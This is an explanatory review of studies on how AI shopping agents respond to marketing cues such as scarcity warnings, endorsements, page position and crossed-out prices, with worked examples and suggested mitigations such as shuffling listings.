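The gap between Wirecutter and the scarcity messages makes sense if the agent treats each message as evidence of quality. An independent review site's top pick is probably a good product, and the agent has little other information when price and rating are equal. A one-hour deadline contains no information about quality, and it doesn't affect an agent that is about to buy anyway. "Limited edition" is more ambiguous because it could mean a special version or a short supply.

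Neither message reports low stock, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* tests one that does. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones marked "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of trials and GPT-4o mini in 88%, whereas Anthropic's Claude Sonnet chose them in 19%. The warning's price equivalent was at most 2% for all six models in the main comparison. For GPT-4o it was 1.6%, slightly less than that of the placebo sentence about a serial number and far less than the 19.8% for a recommendation by audio experts.

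ABxLab's ten messages include no such placebo. Part of the average effect may come from the extra line under the title, although that can't explain why one line worked much better than another.

"Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes the deal itself, but its value depends on the product. Cherep and colleagues separated consumables such as cheese and chocolate from durable goods such as mirrors and cameras, because few buyers need a second mirror. In fully matched pairs, the offer's effect was 58.0 points for consumables and 49.0 for durables, so the agents distinguished only slightly between a useful second item and a nearly useless one.

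### Telling the agent what the user wants

In the main experiment, the agent gets no information about the user's tastes. For six models, Cherep and colleagues added a short description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts". Each of the eight descriptions raised or lowered the importance of ratings, price, expert recommendations, or ratings and price together.

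The user descriptions strongly affected which information the agents relied on. When the user distrusted experts, the cue had almost no effect and sometimes had the opposite effect, while ratings and prices still influenced choices. When the user valued experts highly, the agents followed the cue nearly every time and mostly ignored ratings and prices. Similarly, when a description made ratings less important, price mattered more, and vice versa.

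One sentence from the user can therefore remove most of a cue's influence, at least in this setting. The agents seem to treat an endorsement as acceptable evidence until someone tells them otherwise. But an agent that treats "tight budget" as a rule to buy the cheapest product would choose badly for someone on a tight budget who would still pay a dollar more for a much better kettle.

### What the agents wrote before choosing

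Each agent writes down its reasoning and notes, so Cherep and colleagues could check whether it mentioned the cue. The instructions require agents to store useful information from every page. In one published example, an agent looking at a $38.99 headset had clearly seen the no-returns notice, because it copied the notice into its notes next to the price and the rating.

The researchers used GPT-4o to read these texts at scale, record whether the agent mentioned price, ratings, the cue or something else, and judge which of these had decided the choice. How often agents mentioned each factor broadly matched its measured effect on their choices, but the proposed order of ratings, then price, then cues was hard to see in the texts.

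These texts are weaker evidence than the choices. Cherep and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not describe what determined its answer. The judge could also misread the text, and it put a large share of its verdicts under "other". It was told to count a cue as decisive only if the agent explicitly mentioned it, so it would have missed any influence the agent left out. The controlled placement of the message avoids this problem because the cue's effect can be measured from the choices, whatever the agent writes.

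### How people chose from the same pairs

Cherep and colleagues recruited 30 paid participants through the website Prolific and had each make 50 choices. Together, their choices covered the same 1,500 trials as the models, but only with comparable pairs. People favoured the cued product by 9.9 points, the cheaper one by 9.4, the higher-rated one by 5.0 and the first one by 4.0. Only the cue effect was statistically significant, and most of it came from the Wirecutter endorsement.

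Averaged over the four factors, sensitivity was about 7 points for people and ranged from about 13 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 31 for Claude Sonnet 4 among the models. This average supports the claim that agents respond more strongly than people, but it depends heavily on ratings, which a shopper may have good reason to follow. Models and people were much closer on cues alone. In the comparable pairs that people also saw, only eight of the 17 models had a larger cue effect than people did. GPT-5's effect was slightly larger than people's, at 13.4 points, while o3's was smaller, at 7.7.

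The 53.3 points for GPT-5 in fully matched pairs can't be compared with a human result, because no people were shown those pairs. People, too, might follow a label more often when price and rating are equal.

### The basket game

The word "hypersensitive" comes from an earlier paper, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), which used a game rather than a shop. Psychologists had already run the game with people. The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding hidden quantities of prizes with known point values. The player usually loses two points for each quantity revealed, and so has to decide how many to reveal before choosing. Because every basket has an exact value, researchers can measure whether following a cue helped or hurt.

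The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one version, the game offered a default basket at the start, which the player could accept or decline. People ended up with that basket 51% of the time when it was not offered as the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku took it every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about 90% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for people.

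Accepting the default was usually a good decision because the default was the basket with the most prizes before weighting by value. GPT-4o's average net score rose from 162.7 points when no default was offered to 179.5 when one was, while people's rose from 160.9 to 174.9. Perfect play would have earned about 184. In this version, the models that followed the cue most closely scored no worse than people.

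Suggestions were more harmful. At the start of some rounds, the game recommended a random basket and revealed its largest quantity for free, as an advertisement shows a product's best side. People took the suggested basket 37% of the time. Every model took it more often, from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. People scored about 172 points in these rounds, while no model averaged more than 159. GPT-4o had averaged 171 in rounds without suggestions.

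When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, people switched to the suggested basket 34% of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only 13% of the time and o3-Mini 15%. Most of the other models switched more often than people. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, changed some of their choices but did not remove the extra sensitivity.

These results support calling some models "hypersensitive" to some cues, though the models tested were already old by 2026. They also show that a high rate of following a cue is a poor measure of harm. The models often followed both the default and the early suggestion, but the default usually pointed to a good basket and the early suggestion to a random one.

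### Operator buys a pencil

In *Nudging Our Future*, an undergraduate thesis at Brown University, Shulman (2025) tested Operator, a commercial OpenAI agent that ran on GPT-4o. Operator controlled a web browser and read each page from screenshots. Shulman built a small shop with four pencils and added a "Buy Now" button, a scarcity banner or a badge saying that more than 500 others had bought the item that day.

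In the first experiment, prices varied randomly from $10 to $20 and ratings from 3 to 5 stars, and one pencil carried a cue. Operator completed 201 purchases for each cue. The "Buy Now" button nearly tripled the odds of choosing a pencil, and the popularity badge multiplied them by 2.3. The scarcity banner had no detectable effect, but the margin of error ranged from halving the odds to raising them by about two-thirds.

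In the second experiment, Shulman made two pencils equally good and the other two more expensive and lower rated, then added a cue to one of the good pencils. Operator chose the pencil with the cue in 16 of 20 trials for each of the three cues, including scarcity. A count that high would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. With so few trials, however, the true rate could be from about 58% to 92%, and the identical counts don't show that the three cues were equally strong.

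The third experiment added a surcharge to the cued pencil. Without a cue, Operator never chose a pencil that cost one cent more than the matched one. With the popularity badge, it chose the more expensive pencil in 7 of 20 trials at a surcharge of one cent, and in 7 of 20 at five cents. The badge had no significant effect at surcharges of 50 cents or more, and the scarcity banner and "Buy Now" button had none at any surcharge. Shulman made 18 such comparisons, and about one might appear significant by chance, so the finding that Operator would pay extra for a pencil with the popularity badge is tentative.

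Scarcity thus seemed ineffective in Shulman's first experiment and powerful in the second, although the agent and the shop were the same. The effect of the stock warning in *A Cue's Hidden Price* also varied for GPT-4o, which nearly always preferred the headphones with the warning at equal prices but stopped favouring them when they cost about 2% more. The same model can therefore seem unaffected by scarcity in one test and choose the scarce product 95% of the time in another.

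### Tests on models from 2026

The ABxLab models are now at least a generation old, but some newer models also respond strongly to cues. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a simulated grocery shop, agents chose between two products in each of six categories, making 21,600 choices in total. The experiment adapted an earlier test on people rather than repeating ABxLab, and it included no scarcity message.

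In one version, the shop preselected a product in each category. In another, a label identified one product as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers switched which product received this treatment, so an agent that ignored it would choose the favoured product half of the time. They also ran each model with its reasoning turned off and with it set to high:

| Cue | Favoured product chosen, reasoning off | Favoured product chosen, reasoning high |
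|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | about 49% |
| Preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning slightly reduced the average effect of preselection and slightly increased that of the satisfaction label. The effect of preselection fell much more for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, the rate expected if preselection had no effect. GPT-5.4-mini chose the product with the satisfaction label 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time in both settings.

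Halimeh and colleagues attribute the opposite effects to the kind of cue. A preselected box contains almost no information, so an agent that thinks through the products has little reason to keep it selected. A claim about customer satisfaction gives the agent something to reason about, so more reasoning can increase the claim's weight. This fits the ABxLab results, where the endorsement with the most apparent information had the largest effect. A shopper who increases an agent's reasoning should therefore not expect it to become less responsive to endorsements.

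A different kind of model showed a similar near-total preference. Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in 2026, returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, when prices were equal, Jev favoured the headphones recommended by audio experts in every trial. But the recommendation was worth only 1.5% of the price, or about $2 on a $130 pair.

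## Position and stock warnings on a page of products

A shop's results page usually shows more than two products, which differ in price, rating and much else, so a cue is only one of many differences that can affect an agent's choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, the 2025 paper behind the conditional logit examples above, Allouah and colleagues tested the effects of position and three kinds of label on such pages. They built a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator) and randomly varied everything on its pages so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

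### Eight products in a grid

The mock shop has eight categories: fitness watches, iPhone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines. Each category has one page, which shows eight real products, copied from Amazon, in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot of the page and a request to find, for example, "a good mousepad" for someone with no particular requirements. It explains its reasoning and names one product.

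The researchers generated 500 random versions of each page, or 4,000 in all. For each version, the software makes these changes:

- It shuffles the eight products among the eight places.
- It multiplies each price by a random factor, which falls between 0.74 and 1.35 about two-thirds of the time.
- It moves each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, so 4.5 stars can become anything from 4.1 to 4.9.
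- It changes the number of reviews, typically to between a third and three times the original.
- It puts a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" tag on one of the others, and "Only X Remaining", with X from 1 to 5, on one product that has neither.

In a real shop, a product may be low in stock because it is good, and endorsements usually go to products that sell well. Assigning the tags at random removes these links, so if agents avoid the product marked "Only 3 Remaining", the tag itself must be the reason.

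The main results come from August 2025 and cover Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with between 3,750 and 3,960 usable choices from each. The researchers turned off extended reasoning where a model offered it because they thought shoppers would not wait for a slow assistant. The agent also can't scroll, open a product page, read reviews or go back to compare, so the experiment measures a quick choice from a single screen.

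The agents had strong favourites even when prices and labels stayed the same. In a separate set of 1,000 trials per category, the researchers shuffled only the products' positions and recorded each product's market share, the proportion of trials in which the agent chose it. The agents often chose mostly the same few products and never chose some others, and the favourite differed between models. Each product appeared about equally often in each position, so the differences in market share come from names, descriptions, pictures, prices and ratings, not position.

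### The best place differs from model to model

The position coefficients are relative to the bottom row and the right-hand column. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 to a product's score and the left-hand column adds 1.122, while the second and third columns add almost nothing. On a page of eight identical products, the top-left one scores 1.045 + 1.122 = 2.167, and e^2.167 is about 8.7. The bottom-right one scores 0, and e^0 is 1. Across all eight products, these terms add up to about 23.4, so GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time. If position didn't matter, it would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

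The same calculation for all three models gives these choice rates:

| Place | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 37% | 11% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 12% | 27% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 12% | 23% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 12% | 15% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 4% | 7% | 14% |
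| Bottom row, column 4 | 4% | 5% | 12% |

(In their slides, Allouah and colleagues print 1.222 instead of 1.122 for GPT-4.1's left-hand column, which would raise the top-left share to 39%.)

All three models choose products in the top row more often, but they differ by column. Claude Sonnet 4 favours the middle of the top row and would choose the top-left product slightly less often than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash leans towards the third and fourth columns and chooses least often from the second, the column Claude chooses most. A seller who pays for the top-left place would gain a great deal with GPT-4.1 but nothing with Claude.

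Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offsets a price increase of 113% for Claude Sonnet 4, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude would choose a kettle at $85 in the top row as often as the same kettle at $40 in the bottom row. Few of the randomised pages had price gaps that wide between similar products, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

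The choice rates in the table also depend on the logit's assumption that a place on the page adds the same amount to a product's score however different the products are. The agents never saw eight identical products in this experiment. In the two-product tests of Cherep and colleagues, viewing order mattered far more when price and rating were equal. If agents use position mainly when they find no other difference, a page of identical products could produce a more lopsided split than 37% to 4%.

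### The scarcity tag did not attract agents

The "Only X Remaining" tag made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to choose a product and had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. If an agent chooses a product 10% of the time without the tag, the August coefficients imply that adding it would lower this to 7.3% for Gemini, 9.1% for GPT-4.1 and 9.3% for Claude. Only the drop for Gemini is statistically significant.

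The researchers repeated the test several times, with different instructions and with a text list in place of the screenshot. The table gives the coefficient of the scarcity tag in each version, with "ns" for results that do not differ significantly from zero:

| Version of the test | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot, August 2025 | −0.076 ns | −0.105 ns | −0.342 |
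| Screenshot, September 2025 | −0.116 ns | 0.007 ns | −0.224 |
| Screenshot, told to ignore position | −0.033 ns | −0.001 ns | −0.131 ns |
| Screenshot, also told the user is price-sensitive | −0.036 ns | −0.060 ns | −0.207 ns |
| Text list | −0.674 | −0.383 | −0.650 |
| Text list, told to ignore position | −0.551 | −0.370 | −0.041 ns |
| Text list, also told the user is price-sensitive | −0.076 ns | −0.303 | 0.177 ns |

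Eight of the 21 coefficients are significantly negative and none is significantly positive. The standard errors are small enough to rule out a strong positive effect in the screenshot tests. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 in August, an effect at the top of the plausible range would raise a 10% share to only about 11%.

The clearest negative effects appear in the text lists, where the tag would cut a 10% share to 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.0% for GPT-4.1 and 5.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One possible reason is that agents sometimes overlook a small tag in a screenshot, whereas in a text list it is as easy to read as the price. The wording may also matter. In an example published by Allouah and colleagues, each product in the list has a field named "scarcity_tag", set to "false" for products without the warning. If the marked product has "true" there, the agent reads a marketing term for a sales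 tactic instead of "Only 3 Remaining", and may be less likely to choose the product for that reason. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so the text results are weak evidence about how agents respond to an ordinary stock warning.

These findings need not contradict GPT-4o's near-total preference for headphones with a stock warning. That warning was worth only 1.6% of the price, an effect too small for ACES to detect. With GPT-4.1's price coefficient of −1.612, a 1.6% price advantage is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.026, roughly a quarter of the standard error on the scarcity tag. A warning could therefore decide nearly every choice between two equal products and still have no detectable effect on a page where prices commonly differ by a third. The two tests used different models and wordings, so this shows only that the results are compatible. It would not explain Gemini's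 aversion.

### Sponsored and endorsed products

The other two tags had consistent, opposite effects. "Sponsored" lowered the choice rate from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9% across the three models. "Overall Pick", which reads as the shop's own recommendation, raised it from 10% to 20% for GPT-4.1, 24% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Overall Pick" had a larger effect in the text lists, where the choice rate rose to between 56% and 73%. "Sponsored" cut GPT-4.1's choice rate in those lists from 10% to 1.8% but had no significant effect on Gemini's.

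The scarcity tag's effect was thus closer to that of a "Sponsored" tag than to that of a recommendation. Advertising on such a page may still be worth the money despite the penalty for "Sponsored", because an advertiser usually also buys a better position. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 to a product's score, and the "Sponsored" tag subtracts only 0.248.

### Telling the agent to ignore position

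In September 2025 the researchers repeated the screenshot test to see whether an instruction would remove the position effect. They added the sentence "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" to the request, then ran another version that also included "The user is price sensitive". The next table converts the top-row coefficients into the share of choices that would go to the top row if all eight products were identical. Without a position effect, that share would be 50%.

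| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard request | 78% | 75% | 66% |
| Ignore position | 74% | 73% | 60% |
| Ignore position, user is price-sensitive | 65% | 65% | 45% |

Telling the models to ignore position reduced its effect but did not remove it, as Allouah and colleagues conclude. They call the changes for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 statistically insignificant, which seems too cautious for Claude. Its top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, a drop of more than three standard errors, though still a small one given that the instruction was explicit.

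Telling the agents that the user was price-sensitive helped the buyer much more. A good position then did little to offset a higher price. In September, the top row's price equivalent fell from about 105% under the standard request to about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 97% to 7% for GPT-4.1. The endorsement also lost nearly all its influence, with a coefficient close to zero for both models. As in the two-product tests, stating plainly what the user wants worked better than leaving the agent to its own judgement. However, the agents also gave less weight to ratings.

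The "ignore position" request also told the agent to judge products only on their description, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". The word "perhaps" may explain why the endorsement had less effect in this version, where its coefficient fell from 1.009 to 0.686 for Claude Sonnet 4. A cleaner test would have left tags out of the instruction.

### Text lists and model updates

The position effect persisted when the researchers replaced the picture of the page with a numbered text list of the eight products, to test whether the effect came from the way a model processes images. The list was similar to the data feed a retailer might supply to an AI assistant. If the products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first item 30% of the time and the eighth 4% of the time, with a fairly steady decline between them. GPT-4.1 would choose the first item 27% of the time and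 each of the others 8% to 13% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third item, at 22%, but the researchers ran only 100 lists per category on this model, and no other position differed significantly from the last.

A model's preferred position on the screen doesn't carry over neatly to a text list. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the top-left product on the page only 11% of the time, but it strongly favours the first item in the text version. The instruction to ignore position again had a limited effect there, lowering the coefficient for the first item from 2.010 to 1.947 for Claude and from 1.078 to 0.743 for GPT-4.1. When the researchers added that the user was price-sensitive, GPT-4.1's preference for the first item disappeared.

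Position effects can also change when the shop stays the same. The Gemini 2.5 Flash update that reversed the model's row preference would have raised the top row's share from a nearly neutral 48% in the preview to 64% in the release, with identical products. The release's top-row share also rose from 59% to 66% between August and September under the same request, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

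The update also changed which products the agent bought. The most popular office lamp changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the most popular toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. One Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, though its listing had not changed. A seller who had tailored a listing to the preview version could have lost the benefit when the model was updated. A test result for "Gemini 2.5 Flash" is therefore of limited use without the date and version.

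Allouah and colleagues revised their paper in December 2025, adding Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They report that position effects still differ between models, a Sponsored tag still lowers the chance of selection and a platform endorsement still raises it. They also report that agents have become better at simple tasks with one clearly correct answer, but strong position effects persist, including in text lists. The coefficients and choice rates given here are all for the models of mid-2025.

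### Opening a listing and choosing it

ACES shows every product on one screen, so the agent has all eight in front of it when it chooses. In an ordinary shop, an agent first decides which listings to open and then picks one of those. Position can affect either stage. Suppose an agent opens the first kettle in a list 90% of the time and the tenth 60% of the time, and buys any kettle it has opened with a probability of 20%. The first kettle sells in 18% of trials and the tenth in 12%, although the agent shows no position effect at all among the kettles it has read about. (These numbers are invented.)

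In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) measured the two stages separately. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did. Both were less likely to inspect listings further down the ranking, but the decline was smaller for the agents.

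Unlike the people studied, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page, so a product near the bottom could do better than one halfway down. Wadi and Ma compare this to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models tend to use information in the middle of a long text less well than information near its beginning or end.

At the choice stage, position had an effect mainly when reasoning effort was low. Every model that penalised the middle listings did so less at higher effort. The agents in ACES chose without extended reasoning, so its figures may describe the setting in which position matters most, and agents that reason more might spread their choices more evenly. Similarly, in the grocery experiment by Halimeh and colleagues, more reasoning weakened the effect of a preselected product, a cue that, like position, gives an agent very little to reason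 about.

Wadi and Ma suggest that displayed attributes may matter more than placement when people delegate the search. This is a more optimistic reading than the one in ACES, but both studies find that the effect of placement differs between models and that a higher position is not always better. Extra reasoning takes time and costs money, and a shopper may not know which setting an assistant uses.

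The order in which offers arrive can also affect an agent's choice. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents contact businesses' agents and receive proposals from them. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. An agent can accept a proposal before rival businesses have made theirs, so the cause may be more a failure to wait and compare than a preference for the first position. A business could exploit this by replying quickly, without changing its price or wording.

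### Shuffling the listings

Software can cancel a position effect without changing the model by reordering the listings before the model reads them. For example, an agent with GPT-4.1's position coefficients might be choosing among eight $40 kettles, one of which is better than the rest by a score of 1. If the shop puts the better kettle at the bottom right, the agent buys it 11% of the time and the ordinary kettle at the top left 35% of the time. If the software shuffles the kettles before each purchase, the agent buys the better one 26% of the time and each of the others about 11% of the time.

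Shuffling the products once before each purchase keeps any one seller from having an advantage over many purchases, but it does little for the individual buyer, who would still get an ordinary kettle about three times out of four. The agent follows position as much as before, and chance now decides which product benefits. To help the buyer, the software has to run the comparison several times with different orders and combine the results, for example by choosing the product picked most often.

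Random orders work, but a rotation is more efficient. The software moves every kettle one place along after each run, so after eight runs each kettle has been in each place once and none has had better places than another. In the example, the better kettle would get an average of about two picks in eight runs and each ordinary kettle a little under one, so an ordinary kettle could easily tie or win. After 80 runs, the averages would be about 21 picks for the better kettle and eight or nine for each ordinary one, so an ordinary kettle would seldom tie or win by chance.

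For two kettles, running the agent twice, with each kettle listed first once, may be enough to be useful. If the agent picks the same kettle both times, the software accepts the choice. Otherwise, position probably determined the choice, and the software can treat the kettles as tied and buy the cheaper one or ask the user. An agent that picks the first listing 95% of the time would pick different kettles in about 90% of such pairs of runs.

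Each extra run requires another call to the model, which takes time and money. Eight rotations cost roughly eight times as much as one comparison, and 80 runs would make little sense for a purchase as small as a kettle. Shuffling can also discard useful information, because a shop's ranking may reflect how well each product fits the search. It works only on listings that the software has already collected, so it can't help a product on a second page that the agent never opens, or an offer that arrives after the agent has accepted another.

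Averaging over the orders does not remove the effect of a scarcity tag, because the tag moves with the product. The model reads "only 3 left" beside the same kettle whether that kettle is listed first or last. In the earlier two-kettle example, the kettle with the tag got 64% of the picks over both orders, instead of 50%.

Taking a vote can even strengthen the cue's effect. If the software runs that comparison 100 times, half in each order, and buys whichever kettle is chosen most often, a moderate lean toward the cue in single choices will make it buy the kettle with the cue more than 99% of the time. Likewise, an agent that tends to avoid low stock would avoid it almost every time.

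To cancel a stock warning's effect, the software would have to delete it from the listing before the model reads it. This is easy for a fixed label but harder for a sentence within a description. Unlike shuffling the products, deleting a warning can also remove true and useful information. For example, a user who needs four matching kettles would want the agent to know that the shop has only three.

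## Crossed-out prices and other anchors

A crossed-out price, like a stock warning, stays with its product when software shuffles the listings. It also shows the agent a second number, and in people, seeing one number first can change how much they think something is worth. Testing whether the same happens to an agent is harder than testing a stock warning, partly because researchers use the word "anchoring" for several effects.

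### Three effects called anchoring

In the original sense of anchoring, an irrelevant number shifts an estimate, as the wheel of fortune shifted people's guesses about the United Nations. In a shop, the irrelevant number could be the last two digits of an order number. An agent would be anchoring in this sense if it valued a kettle more highly after reading an order number ending in 89 than after reading one ending in 29.

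A reference price is different because it is a claim, here that the kettle used to cost $89. If that claim is true, an agent that takes it into account may be reasoning well.

An anchor can also be a product that the agent sees first and then uses as a standard for later ones. After an $89 kettle, a $49 kettle may look cheap. But if a shop always shows the $89 kettle first and the agent buys the $49 one, the agent may simply favour whatever it viewed last, as most of the ABxLab models did with matched products. Swapping the order tests for this. If the agent then switches to the $89 kettle, it is following position. If it stays with the $49 kettle, position can't explain the choice, though an ordinary preference for lower prices could. To isolate the anchor's effect, the experimenter would also have to vary the price of the first kettle and check whether the agent values the second one differently.

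When both kettles have the same price, the first price can't serve as a higher or lower anchor for the second, so any effect of order between identical listings is a position effect.

### Two identical kettles at $49

A stock warning such as "Only 3 left" is easy to test on two identical kettles because it applies to only one of them. An anchor can affect both. For example, a "Kettles up to $89" banner above both listings may raise the agent's valuation of each kettle by $15. The two increases cancel out in the conditional logit, so the agent would still pick each kettle half of the time, and its choices would show no effect even though the anchor had worked.

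A choice test therefore needs to attach the anchor to only one product. For example, two identical kettles might each cost $49, with "was $89" shown only on kettle A. The anchor can still affect how the agent judges B, because the agent reads both listings before it chooses. If it takes the $89 as evidence of quality, that evidence also applies to B, which is the same kettle.

If the agent picks A in 95 of 100 trials, with the display order balanced, the choice test shows that the label can settle a choice between otherwise equal products. To measure how much the label is worth, the experimenter also needs its price equivalent. A label with a price equivalent of $1 is little more than a tie-break, while one with a price equivalent of $11 could cost the buyer $11.

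A willingness-to-pay test shows the agent one kettle at a time and looks for the highest price at which it would buy. Half of the trials include "was $89" and half don't. If the average limit is $55 without the label and $70 with it, the label has raised the agent's valuation by $15. The two tests can give opposite results:

| What "was $89" does to the agent | Share of choices for A | Highest price for a single kettle |
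|---|---|---|
| Raises its valuation of this kettle, whoever sells it | About 50% | Higher |
| Only breaks ties | Near 100% | Unchanged |
| Makes the marked listing seem the better deal | Near 100% | Probably higher |
| Looks like a sales trick | Below 50% | Unchanged or lower |

The willingness-to-pay test also has weaknesses. The offered price must stay below $89 for the label to make sense, and the claimed discount shrinks as the offer rises. If the agent's limit is higher with the label, the agent may have anchored on the number or drawn a conclusion from the claim about the earlier price. The experimenter could separate these explanations by replacing "was $89" with an order number ending in 89. If only "was $89" raises the limit, the agent is responding to the claim about the earlier price.

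The request also matters, because an agent not told to save money may have no clear spending limit. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), models chose products from pictures of shelves with price tags. When the request didn't mention price, they chose by product rather than price, although they had read the price on at least 99% of shelves. When the request described a shopper on a tight budget, a 1% higher price reduced a product's share of choices by about 2.3% for Qwen3.8-Flash and 2.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5, close to the average of 2.6% in published studies of human buyers. A crossed-out price could likewise have a large effect under one request and no apparent effect under another.

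### Experiments with former prices

The largest experiments on agents don't test reference prices. The ten messages of Cherep and colleagues, the tags in ACES and the cue list of *A Cue's Hidden Price* all omit them, so none of the three studies tests the kettle example. Sabbah and Acar did test crossed-out prices and found inconsistent or negative effects. Several other studies from 2026 use similar designs, but none offers a choice between identical listings.

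*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on when an agent may buy without asking, includes a "flash" deal condition. The product's price has been cut from about 150% of the user's budget to about 99%, and the offer ends soon. This resembles a real promotion, but because the deadline and the former price appear together, a change in the agent's behaviour couldn't be attributed to either one alone.

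Discount badges may also affect how long an agent keeps looking. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing. With discount and bestseller badges on the page, the agents took roughly half as many steps to finish a task. The reduction was statistically significant for DeepSeek and Claude but not for Operator. The study didn't test discount badges separately from bestseller badges. Fewer steps could mean that the agents compared fewer products or that the badges helped them find a suitable one sooner.

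A claim about price can even lead a model to skip comparing prices. In an example from *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), a model had to find the best deal among three sizes of a product. It calculated the price per gram and correctly chose the large size, at about $0.70 per gram. When the experimenters put a "BEST PRICE" badge on the medium size, which cost $0.80 per gram, the model skipped the calculation and chose that size, paying 14% more. This is a single example of a deliberate attack, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

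The closest thing to a willingness-to-pay test uses a simulated shopper's own price history. In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026), GPT-5-mini simulates customers of the clothing chain H&M. For one customer who usually pays between $18.98 and $22.93, the model returns the probability of buying a pair of jeans at each of several prices, starting at $11.99. In the published example, the model's explanation was that discounts sharply raised the likelihood of buying, which fell as the price approached the customer's usual spending. The example can't confirm that the model used this spending as a reference price, though the explanation suggests it. The model saw all the prices in one request, and almost any shopper is more likely to buy at a lower price. A proper test would keep the jeans and the offers the same and change only what the customer usually pays.

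Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, ran such an experiment on people, setting different base prices on more than 800 vending machines for three to six months and then introducing the same discounted prices on all of them. The prices people had seen earlier affected what they bought afterwards. An agent that starts each purchase afresh doesn't remember earlier prices, so its reference price has to come from the page, the user, its training or notes it has kept. This gives whoever writes the page more control over the reference price.

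Comparing a claimed discount with a real one would also help. *PriceBench* (2026) measured how strongly agents that make bookings respond to the actual price. The coefficient on the logarithm of price was −7.02 for GPT-5.4 and −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. If the same coefficients applied to kettles, GPT-5.4 would choose a $49 kettle over an identical $89 one about 98% of the time, and the Qwen model only 56% of the time. These figures are rough, since a straight-line response to price fits GPT-5.4 better than a logarithmic one, but they give a scale for judging the effect of a "was $89" label. If the label raised the Qwen model's choice of a $49 kettle from 50% to 60%, the claimed $40 saving would have had more effect than a real one.

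### Irrelevant numbers and model estimates

Research on anchoring in language models began with estimates rather than purchases. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave models questions with biased hints and found that the hints shifted the answers. Asking the model to reason step by step, reflect on its answer or ignore the hint was not enough to fix this. They recommend giving the model hints from many angles, so that no single one dominates. For the kettle, this would mean supplying its price at several shops as well as the seller's "was $89".

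*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) compared anchors that are part of the question, such as when it asks whether the answer is higher or lower than a number, with anchors that the model only sees beforehand. Reasoning models were the least affected, and reasoning worked better than any other remedy, but no remedy removed the effect. This result is more encouraging for step-by-step reasoning than Lou and Sun's, but the two are compatible because reasoning can reduce an effect without eliminating it, and a model trained to reason may reduce it more than an older model that has only been told to reason.

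A model may also have read about the classic anchoring experiments in training and may repeat their results, so *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) used different questions and anchors. It also examined the probabilities that six open models gave to each possible answer, which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer. The probabilities mostly shifted towards the anchor, by amounts that varied greatly between models. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, all small and old by 2026, ranked highest on a combined score. This ranking is poor evidence that larger models resist anchors, because the score also measures whether the model's computation can be traced to the anchor, and some lower-ranked models shifted substantially too.

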